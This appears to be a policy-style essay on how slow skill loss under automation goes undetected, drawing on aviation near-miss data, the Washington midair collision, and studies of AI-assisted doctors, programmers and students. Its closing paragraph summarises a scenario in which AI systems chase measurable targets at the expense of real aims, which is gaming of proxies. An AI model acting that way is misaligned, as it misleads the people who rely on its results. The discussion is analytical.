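The third failure resembled the one on Air France 447. The team blocked the simulated air-pressure system, which made every airspeed indicator unreliable. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the warning that shakes the control column, so at least 14 diagnosed the problem and still flew towards a stall. Recognising a failure and knowing how to fly through it are separate abilities, so a written test of the first would have made these pilots look well prepared.

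Pilots who said their recurrent training had at least occasionally included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. The researchers suggested that pilots in such sessions may rehearse a few familiar failures without learning a general method for unfamiliar ones.

The percentages are rough because the study included only 16 pilots. The team also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it inferred the decline from their accounts of what they had once learned and no longer practised. A 1971 study supports this inference for cognitive skills. After four months without practice, its pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight.

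A 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study, cited by the DOT Office of Inspector General, seems to contradict the reassuring result on control. Thirty experienced airline pilots flew standard manoeuvres on basic instruments. On a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while the 2010 study graded pilots against the licensing standard, which a pilot can miss without making an error that large. In the 2010 study, 80 percent of the pilots also said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, so asking pilots about their habits would not have revealed the low scores.

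"Manual skill" therefore includes at least controlling the aircraft, knowing its position, diagnosing faults, and responding correctly once the pilot knows what has failed. Counting the minutes flown with the autopilot off measures practice at controlling the aircraft, but little of the rest. Crash investigations can have a similar bias. The exercises in the 2013 training rule include stalls, slow flight, bounced landings, and hand-flown arrivals and departures. Apart from the one on loss of reliable airspeed, they mostly train handling, although thinking skills had faded most among the pilots in Casner's simulator.

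### Reports and recordings

Aviation has two main ways to learn from flights that end safely. The older one relies on people to report near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists six reporting systems that held information about a single American airport. They include separate programmes for airlines and for controllers, mandatory reports, and an Army database. The systems differ in who may read the reports and whether they remove the reporter's name.

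Flight-data monitoring can find problems that nobody reports. An airliner records its speed, height, control positions and much else throughout a flight. Software later compares the recording with limits the airline has set, such as a maximum approach speed, and flags any flight that went outside them. This can show an airline that its pilots often approach one runway too fast, even if no pilot thought it worth reporting.

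The method is better at finding risky flights than lost skill. When the autopilot flies well, the recording looks the same whether or not the pilot could have flown it alone. Pilots who turn the autopilot off to practise are more likely to drift outside the limits, so the software is more likely to flag them.

*Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, describes a 2025 survey in which airline training managers said that fear of appearing in the monitoring data limits how much pilots fly by hand. Pilots "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". Some respondents also said that many airlines discourage or forbid practice on passenger flights, and that less experienced pilots practise least.

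The survey covered training heads and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both numbers), and 30 percent admitted limited knowledge of their own pilots' manual proficiency. That is about seven airlines, too few to support a figure for the whole industry. The true share could be higher, because managers have little reason to volunteer that they don't know how well their pilots fly. Every European airline in the survey claimed to know. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, doubted some of these answers because the airlines had said their safety departments monitored the pilots, which he thought was the training department's job.

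Recorded data can reveal more about skill when analysts look for the right things. Advani described a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, which found that 25 to 30 percent of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings weren't necessarily classed as bad, so a search for bad landings could have missed the habit. According to Advani, a safety department may report a run of hard landings to the training department, which doesn't know what to fix because nobody has established the cause.

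### The warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The collision had little to do with pilots losing skill to automation, but it is a good test of whether aviation acts on warnings that come without a crash, because there had been many such warnings and the systems for collecting them were in place.

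The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. Helicopters on this stretch were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet, but the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. At 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) notes that 75 feet is also the altimeter error that crews may accept in ground checks.

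Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB said it had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. FlightGlobal reported that the count included every case where the two came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the FAA could have used the data at any time. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy asked why nobody had analysed it properly.

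Most of the 15,214 events were not narrow escapes. Controllers at Washington often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye, so a helicopter most of a mile away could have been doing that. The aircraft came within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in 85 of the events, or roughly two a month. Other systems produced different totals because they covered different areas or used different thresholds, as the table shows.

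| Source of the warning | What it recorded near the airport | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by pilots and controllers | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Position data, wide limit | Within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Position data, helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Position data, helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | Within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
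| Army safety database | Mishaps and near misses | None |

Price found that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and that nobody had used some of these systems to track close encounters before the accident. Without a standard definition, nobody could say whether the number was rising or whether Washington was worse than other cities. Still, the position data for Routes 1 and 4 showed airplanes and helicopters passing within 500 feet of each other more than once a week.

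The Army's database was empty because the Army had not collected the data. It had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, and its pilots seldom used the voluntary reporting systems. Price reports that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at least once. Army safety staff did not know this, and helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off a collision warning in an airliner's cockpit. The FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters clear of airliners, but some Army pilots believed that staying at or below the published altitude would do so.

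Frequent warnings had also lost some of their effect in the control tower. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of controllers' conflict alerts are a nuisance. On the night of the collision, the alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controllers' transmissions in half an hour. The controller responded to the final alert within about six seconds by asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could.

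People close to the problem had interpreted the warnings correctly before the collision, but those with the authority to fix it did not act. After an earlier near miss, controllers and helicopter operators formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing Route 4. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the FAA did neither. FAA managers were also supposed to review the helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not produce any record that they had.

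The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first in the official cause the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review routes and data regularly, and its failure to act on earlier recommendations. The board also found that the helicopter crew had not kept visual separation and that the tower team was overloaded. Better data analysis would not have removed all of these causes, but closing the route would have kept the helicopter out of the jet's path.

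### What had changed by December 2026

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around the airport immediately after the collision, and on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision, it removed the disputed stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The working group had asked for much the same change before anyone died. In January 2026 the agency published a rule restricting the use of two runways while helicopters are operating nearby.

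That same month the NTSB completed its investigation and issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The NTSB's summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), reports that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. Several recommendations address these slow signals, including requests that the FAA define close encounters and keep a public database of them, and that the Army start monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

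Progress after that was slower. In July, Homendy said the country was no closer to closing many of the serious gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). In August, Skores reported that aircraft were still getting too close together (*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*, 2026). By September, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Ryan (*NTSB*, 2026). By then the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four other cities and was working on six more.

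One of the disputes concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their own position, which is called ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In. In the NTSB's simulation of the Washington collision, the airliner's crew got a first alert 59 seconds before impact when they had ADS-B In, compared with about 20 seconds with the equipment they actually had. The board had recommended wider use of the technology after earlier collisions, including one between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska in 2019. In November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more.

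Congress took up the matter in 2026 but had not changed the law by 7 December. The Senate and the House had each passed a bill, and on that day the responsible committees announced a compromise, the ROTOR Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), aircraft would have to carry ADS-B In, the military could no longer switch off its position broadcasts on routine flights, and the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives the deadline for ADS-B In as 2031, six years after the collision. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that lawmakers expected to attach the measure to a large year-end bill, and that victims' families had repeatedly gone to the Capitol to press for it.

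The collision did lead to an unusually thorough check of whether the changes worked. At Congress's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, read about 19,000 pages of FAA documents and visited the control towers. In November 2026 it reported that controllers at the airport had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of observation, although the helicopter chart states that they will. The committee had found the same lapse in recordings from the night of the collision. Meanwhile, the FAA had added "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional, but its agreement with the Army still treated them as binding.

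### Advice before deaths, orders after them

In most of these cases, someone in aviation noticed the slowly developing problem before the crash, but the usual response was advice. The FAA encouraged hand-flying in 2013, and by 2025 it was still only recommending, in a circular, that airlines let pilots do more of it. The working group's proposal on Route 4 was also advisory. Binding changes, such as compulsory stall training and the closure of the route, came after people had died. In 2024, the FAA refused to require ADS-B In even though people had died.

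Crashes are a biased sample for judging how well early warnings work. When a near-miss report leads an airline to correct a problem, no accident follows and few people hear of it, whereas an ignored warning becomes famous if an aircraft crashes. Air France 447 and the Washington collision show that early-warning systems can fail badly, but not how often they do. Some of the later work on helicopter routes suggests that the data can reveal hazards at an airport without a collision there. The FAA analysed position data and near-miss reports from other American airports with charted helicopter routes, identified hazards and proposed changes, but it did so only after the Washington collision.

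Aviation's advantage over AI-assisted work in noticing and correcting slow skill loss is therefore smaller than the crash investigations suggest. Aviation has recordings of ordinary flights, reporting systems that people know how to use, and agencies with a duty to act, but between crashes it often lacks the pressure to use them. Near misses are also easier to detect than skill loss. Radar can measure the distance between a helicopter and a jet on every flight, but a pilot's ability to diagnose a strange instrument reading can't be observed until an instrument fails or somebody tests it.

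## How good results with AI hide falling skill

An airline can tell from its flight recordings when the autopilot was on, but most organisations that use AI record only their output, such as the number of reports written, patients examined or complaints resolved. Those records measure assisted performance, which can rise while the same people get worse at working without AI. When good assisted performance hides this decline, the effect is called masking.

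In an invented example, a doctor reading scans finds 80 percent of tumours, an AI system finds 90 percent, and each misses tumours independently of the other. Both miss the same tumour in 2 percent of cases, so together they find 98 percent. Some years later the doctor alone finds only 60 percent, and together they find 96 percent. The doctor now misses twice as many tumours, but the hospital's combined rate has dropped by only two points. If the hospital then buys a system that finds 95 percent, the combined rate returns to 98 percent, even though the doctor alone still finds only 60 percent.

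*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) distinguishes the erosion of an organisation's capability from the mistaken belief that good output proves the capability is still there. A manager can hold that belief about staff whose skills haven't declined, so showing that skill can't be judged from output records doesn't show that skill has been lost. To find out whether it has, somebody has to watch people work without AI.

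### Accountants who lost their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees, that discovered by accident that its accountants had lost skill. The firm used specialised software to track its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and to calculate how much value they lost each year. The work is difficult because the country's tax rules and accounting rules give different figures, and accountants learn to reconcile them mainly through practice.

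The firm decided in 2015 to drop the software to simplify its IT systems. When the researchers arrived in November 2016, they planned to ask in general terms how automation affected accountants' work. Three experienced accountants said they were now struggling to do fixed-asset accounting by hand. Staff had to relearn the work by doing it. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, neither the workers nor their managers had recognised the loss of skill until the software was gone.

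The researchers explain the decline as a loop. The software took over a tedious job, so the accountants practised less, which made them more dependent on it. As their skill declined, they also paid less attention to what the software was doing and checked its output less carefully. Closer checking might have revealed that they no longer understood the calculations.

The evidence is thin in some respects. It comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom did fixed-asset work. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the size of the loss is unknown. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* puts the firm's use of it at seven years, but the same team's earlier report, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), puts it at more than ten.

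The accountants' loss came to light because their company withdrew the software for reasons unrelated to their skills. Such cases are rare because companies seldom withdraw software that works. The earlier report points out that if the automation never fails and nobody removes it, deskilling may stay hidden indefinitely.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence about AI and experienced professionals comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against cancer.

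Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centres were in a trial that turned the system on or off by date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the roughly three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 they did with the AI off, or 22.4 percent. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

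With the AI on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent, compared with 28.4 percent before the doctors had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. A manager who compared only the days with and without AI after it arrived would have concluded that it raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because doctors in them also switched between working with it and without it.

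The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. More of the patients were men in the second period, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for everything, though, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

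Much of the result also comes from one centre, where the detection rate fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent. By the paper's counts, the combined rate at the other three centres fell from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. An unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average without any change in skill, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop.

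Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers attribute the drop to doctors getting used to AI and becoming less motivated and less focused without it. Such doctors may be looking less carefully, and could perhaps return to their old standard after a reminder. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which would have helped to separate reduced effort from reduced ability.

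Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

### Programmers who finished the task but learned less

Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had the skill being studied, the participants in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) were trying to acquire one. The study, part of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, was a randomized trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. All could search the web, and half also had an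 AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check AI-written code. This is probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out how to fix them.

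An employer who saw only the finished tasks would have ranked the group with the assistant higher. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston calls this a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning". A developer interviewed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) had experienced it at work. In the first month of the job, the developer submitted code that AI had mostly written. No one noticed a problem until the code review, when the developer could not explain the code's structure.

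Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write everything averaged 39 percent, while those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. The two people who had it write code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 percent. Each group had between two and seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people more than the approach.

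The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. The results show that people who used the AI assistant learned less, but not whether they would have caught up with more practice, or whether the other group would have remembered the material a month later. Participants also had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with AI agents, which now do much more of the work, but they did not test this.

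### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a larger experiment at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. For the practice, the researchers gave some classes an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, gave others a version that offered hints but not answers, and left the rest with their textbooks.

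Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group in practice and 17 percent lower on the exam. Both figures are relative to the textbook group's scores. On the exam, that group averaged 32 percent of the available marks, and the chatbot lowered this by about five percentage points. The gap between Anthropic's two groups of programmers was 17 percentage points, which is much larger than the students' 17 percent drop.

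The chatbot answered only about half of the practice problems correctly. The researchers compared its errors with the students' later mistakes and concluded that the harm came mainly from students using it as a crutch, rather than from learning wrong methods from it. If so, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further without preventing the harm.

The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

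The exam, like the quiz on Trio, took place in the same session as the practice, so it measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of existing knowledge.

### Larger studies and longer delays

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and several other studies with similar results. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved performance while it was available and harmed it afterwards. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The average effect was a little over half the size of the one Shen and Tamkin found. Barcaui's experiment with 120 students tested memory after a longer gap. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

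Rismanchian and colleagues found the clearest example of masking outside an experiment when they analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving. The researchers couldn't tell which students used AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it covers a real course at a much larger scale.

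Shen and Tamkin had the same problem when designing their trial. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. They switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An "unaided" test that nobody supervises may also be measuring assisted performance.

Some of the 2026 evidence is less clear. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles. From the first phase to the last, scores rose by 1.95 points for people with no AI, 1.66 for those whose AI help cost them a lot, and 1.32 for those whose AI help cost them little. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak because chance could fairly easily produce the gap between the no-AI and low-cost groups. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026)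 found that newer competitive programmers practise in a way that looks like AI-assisted practice, but did not establish that AI was the reason.

### People who kept or gained skill

AI can also leave people better at working alone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a supervised trial with 211 students. A single study session without AI raised test scores considerably, and access to AI during the session increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The first test's result may be somewhat inflated, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on it. According to Fan, the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to AI.

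Some AI tools leave the work to the learner and only comment on it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, also described by Fan, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation, a large effect.

Bastani's guided chatbot did no measurable harm. Students who used it scored 127 percent higher than the textbook group in practice and almost exactly the same on the exam, though the margin of error allows for an effect on exam scores of anywhere from about 9 percent worse to 7 percent better. The practice scores were therefore a misleading measure of learning, and the students believed the chatbot had improved their exam results. Teachers had given the chatbot the correct solutions and common mistakes for every problem, so a general-purpose chatbot with a "study mode" may not work as well. By mid-2026, Fan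 had found no published study of whether any such mode helps people learn.

Some evidence from workplaces is also encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-service agents whose software suggested replies during customer chats. With the tool, agents resolved about 15 percent more issues. During unexpected outages, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. They could edit or ignore each suggestion, which kept them involved in every conversation. However, outages are short, and speed is only part of good service.

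Many workers say AI has helped them learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and about 37 percent described doing work that had been beyond them before. Some said they had learned new skills. The survey did not test what they could do without AI, and such self-reports can be wrong, as they were for Bastani's students, who thought they had learned more than they had.

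A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking and don't when the AI does it. Fan considers this a strong candidate but not established. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI tool, but the people in these studies chose how much of the thinking to hand over. Those who ask for explanations may be keener or more able to begin with.

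### Lost skill, missed learning and reduced effort

Most of these studies were not designed to detect the loss of an existing skill, though news reports often group them as evidence of deskilling. The table shows what each one can establish.

| Study | Was unaided performance measured before AI use? | When did people work unaided? | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, doctors | Yes | On days with the AI off, over about three months | Worse unaided results, from lost skill or reduced effort |
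| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, accountants | No | After the firm withdrew the software | Lasting loss, by the workers' own account |
| Shen and Tamkin, programmers | No, the library was new to them | Immediately after the task | Failure to learn |
| Bastani and colleagues, school students | Only through earlier grades | In the same 90-minute session | Failure to learn |
| Contractor and Reyes, students | Yes | The same day and a week later | Learning that lasts at least a week |
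| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer service | Yes | During outages | Gains that survive brief interruptions |

To show lasting skill loss, researchers would have to test skilled people without AI, have a randomly chosen half use it for months, then take it away and test everyone several times. If the AI group did worse at first but recovered within a day or two, the cause was probably habit or effort. If they were still worse after weeks of trying, they had lost skill. None of the studies in the table did this. The study of accountants comes closest, but it had no earlier scores to compare with, and neither did Casner's simulator study of pilots. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

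### Why a single hospital may see nothing

Even if the Polish drop is real, a hospital needs enough colonoscopies of its own to tell whether its doctors have declined in the same way. Its detection rate can also fall by chance, in months when fewer patients have adenomas.

Statisticians usually set two standards for this. At 5 percent significance, a hospital whose doctors have not changed has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly concluding that they have. At 80 percent power, a hospital whose doctors really have declined by the stated amount has a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The number of procedures needed in each period, n, is then approximately

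n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

where a is the old detection rate, b is the new one and p is the average of the two. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the top line comes to about 2.97 and the bottom line is 0.06 squared, or 0.0036. The answer is about 825 unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrives and another 825 afterwards.

If the rate falls by only one point, from 28.4 to 27.4 percent, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator shrinks to 0.0001. The hospital then needs about 31,600 unaided colonoscopies in each period to detect the drop. Because the formula squares the difference, a drop one-sixth the size takes nearly forty times as many procedures.

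Each centre in the Polish study performed about 200 colonoscopies in the three months before it introduced the AI. With 200 before and 200 after, a centre would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting the full six-point drop. To detect a one-point drop reliably, it would need almost forty years of records from before the AI and as many from after.

An individual doctor has even less chance of noticing. The doctors in the study averaged about 40 unaided colonoscopies in each period. With so few, a six-point drop would be statistically significant less than one time in ten. A doctor's detection rate would have to fall from 28.4 percent to roughly 5 percent before a test was likely to detect the change. A hospital that tested all 19 doctors separately should also expect about one false alarm even if nobody's detection rate had changed. Budzyń and colleagues warn against reading much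 into their figures for individual doctors for the same reason.

In a country that performs a million colonoscopies a year, a one-point drop would mean that doctors miss adenomas in 10,000 patients a year that they would previously have found. No single hospital could detect this drop in its own figures, but about 160 centres the size of the Polish ones could together collect enough procedures to detect it in three months.

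Even when enough records are pooled to solve the problem of chance, differences between patients can still affect the detection rate. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by five percentage points, the overall detection rate would drop by about one point even if every doctor was as good as before. The pooled records therefore need to include patients' ages and other risk factors, as well as whether the AI was on. The formula also treats every colonoscopy as independent, but those done by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, which can change the number required.

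Even a perfect national database could not show whether doctors' unaided skill was falling if every hospital left the AI on all the time, because it would contain no unaided procedures from after the AI arrived. The Polish researchers had 648 such colonoscopies to study only because a trial required the centres to switch the AI off on certain days. Hospitals need a similar arrangement, or routine unaided testing, to produce this data.

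### From these studies to a whole society

None of these studies shows that a society is losing competence. Fan points out that AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, but these show what people asked for and received, not what they could do alone. Experiments measure unaided ability, but usually in a thousand people or fewer. Fan concludes that the existing evidence does not show whether the population as a whole is losing competence.

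The large datasets also show productivity gains more clearly than failures to learn. Fan compared AI use across 670 American occupations and found it concentrated in those that require a degree. Many people in those jobs learned their skills before AI was available, and their productivity gains are easy to see. Students and trainees are more at risk of never learning the skills at all. They also use AI heavily, but their conversations with it do not show whether they are learning.

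Adding up the effects on individuals wouldn't show whether a society has kept enough skill, because not everyone needs every skill. If most accountants forgot how to value fixed assets by hand but one in ten still practised, the country might have enough people to check the software and teach the others. If the average accountant's skill declined only slightly but all the experts retired, it might not. Researchers can't distinguish these situations from the average score in an experiment. The experiments also leave out people who never enter a profession because firms hire fewer juniors.

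People may also gain skills that these tests do not measure, such as directing AI agents or working in fields they could not work in before. A programmer who scores badly on a quiz about one library may have used the time AI saved to learn something more useful.

Perhaps the largest gap is that most of the experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, while a society would lose competence over decades, as one generation of workers replaced another. Small losses might accumulate over that time, or people might adapt and recover. To find out, researchers would have to test the same skills without AI in representative groups every few years. Fan knows of no system that does this for the effects of AI.

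## Why slow loss has no obvious event to investigate

Annex 13 and national laws require an inquiry after an airline crash, but no comparable rule applies when a skill fades. Suppose that over ten years a country's doctors become steadily worse at diagnosis without AI, while hospitals' results with AI hold steady. A doctor who suspected this would probably find no office responsible for receiving a report about it, and an official who did receive one could accurately reply that there was no specific event to investigate.

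### Why nobody opens a file

The patients harmed would have no way of finding one another. In the earlier example of a one-point fall in detection, doctors would miss growths in an extra 10,000 patients a year, over forty times the number of people aboard Air France 447. But these patients would live across the country, most would never develop cancer, and those who did would fall ill years later. Neither they nor their doctors could tell whether a doctor in better practice would have seen the growth. By contrast, the families of the Colgan victims knew who they were within days and could go to Congress together.

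If the national figures did show a fall, officials could attribute it to older patients, short-staffed hospitals or different equipment. The Polish colonoscopy study covered only about six months, yet its researchers had to allow for a change in their patients and a suspended screening programme. Over ten years, researchers would have many more changes to allow for.

The usual way to separate such causes is to compare hospitals that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Once nearly all hospitals have adopted it, the few that haven't probably differ in other ways, perhaps by being smaller or poorer, and those differences could cause a gap in results.

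People's idea of normal performance also shifts. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural level, and so measured only the decline since then. In medicine, a doctor might start work when colleagues find growths in 30 percent of patients and retire when they find them in 27 percent. A successor who starts at 27 percent might retire at 24. Each would see a three-point fall, and only someone with records from both careers would know that the total was six points.

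Finally, responsibility is divided. A hospital answers for its patients' results, a medical school for its students' exams, a licensing body for individual doctors and a device regulator for the software. All of them could do their jobs properly while the profession's unaided skill declined, because none of those jobs includes measuring that skill.

### Focusing events and creeping crises

Political scientists have studied why some problems get governments' attention and others don't. Thomas Birkland, in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), describes a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same moment, so officials have no time to prepare a response or play the problem down.

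A slow loss of skill does harm, as an air crash does, but it lacks the other features that make a crash an obvious event to investigate. Specialists might know about it for years before the public does. During that time, a government can commission a review, wait for more data or leave the matter to its successor without anyone noticing that it has made a decision.

In Birkland's account, a disaster leads to reform only if organised groups use it to press for change, and other groups may try to contain it. The Colgan families were one group that pressed for change. Slow skill loss creates no comparable group. A medical association could take up the cause, but it would have to say publicly that its own members' skills were declining.

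Slow problems can still attract attention. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard use the term "creeping crisis" for a threat to important values or systems that develops over a long time, gives warning through smaller events and never gets an adequate response. People may know about such a crisis throughout, but their interest rises and falls as other news competes with it. The detection lag is therefore only part of the delay in correcting it. The helicopter traffic near Washington was this kind of problem, since controllers had identified the danger and proposed a remedy before the collision.

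*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses damage to the ozone layer as a precedent for harm that builds up without a single triggering event. In 1974, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and air conditioners, might be destroying ozone. Thinner ozone lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer, but nobody with skin cancer could have traced it to a refrigerator. In 1987, governments signed a treaty to phase out the gases, and it took effect in 1989, fifteen years after the warning.

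Governments had taken some steps in the meantime. The United States, for example, banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978. But the treaty came only after 1985, when British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Their finding gave a gradual process a date and a place, much as a disaster would have. They could detect the loss because a research station had measured ozone since the 1950s, so they knew the earlier level. The ozone case shows that governments can correct a slow harm without waiting for a catastrophe, but here they had a physical quantity to measure and a record from before the decline.

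### AI failure without a moment of failure

Some of the best-known writing on AI risk also describes failure with no clear event. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A police force can find out by trial and error what lowers the number of reported crimes, and discouraging complaints is one way to do it. Finding out what prevents crime is much harder. Christiano expects AI to become extremely good at reaching measurable targets, and the gap between those targets and the real aims to grow as a result.

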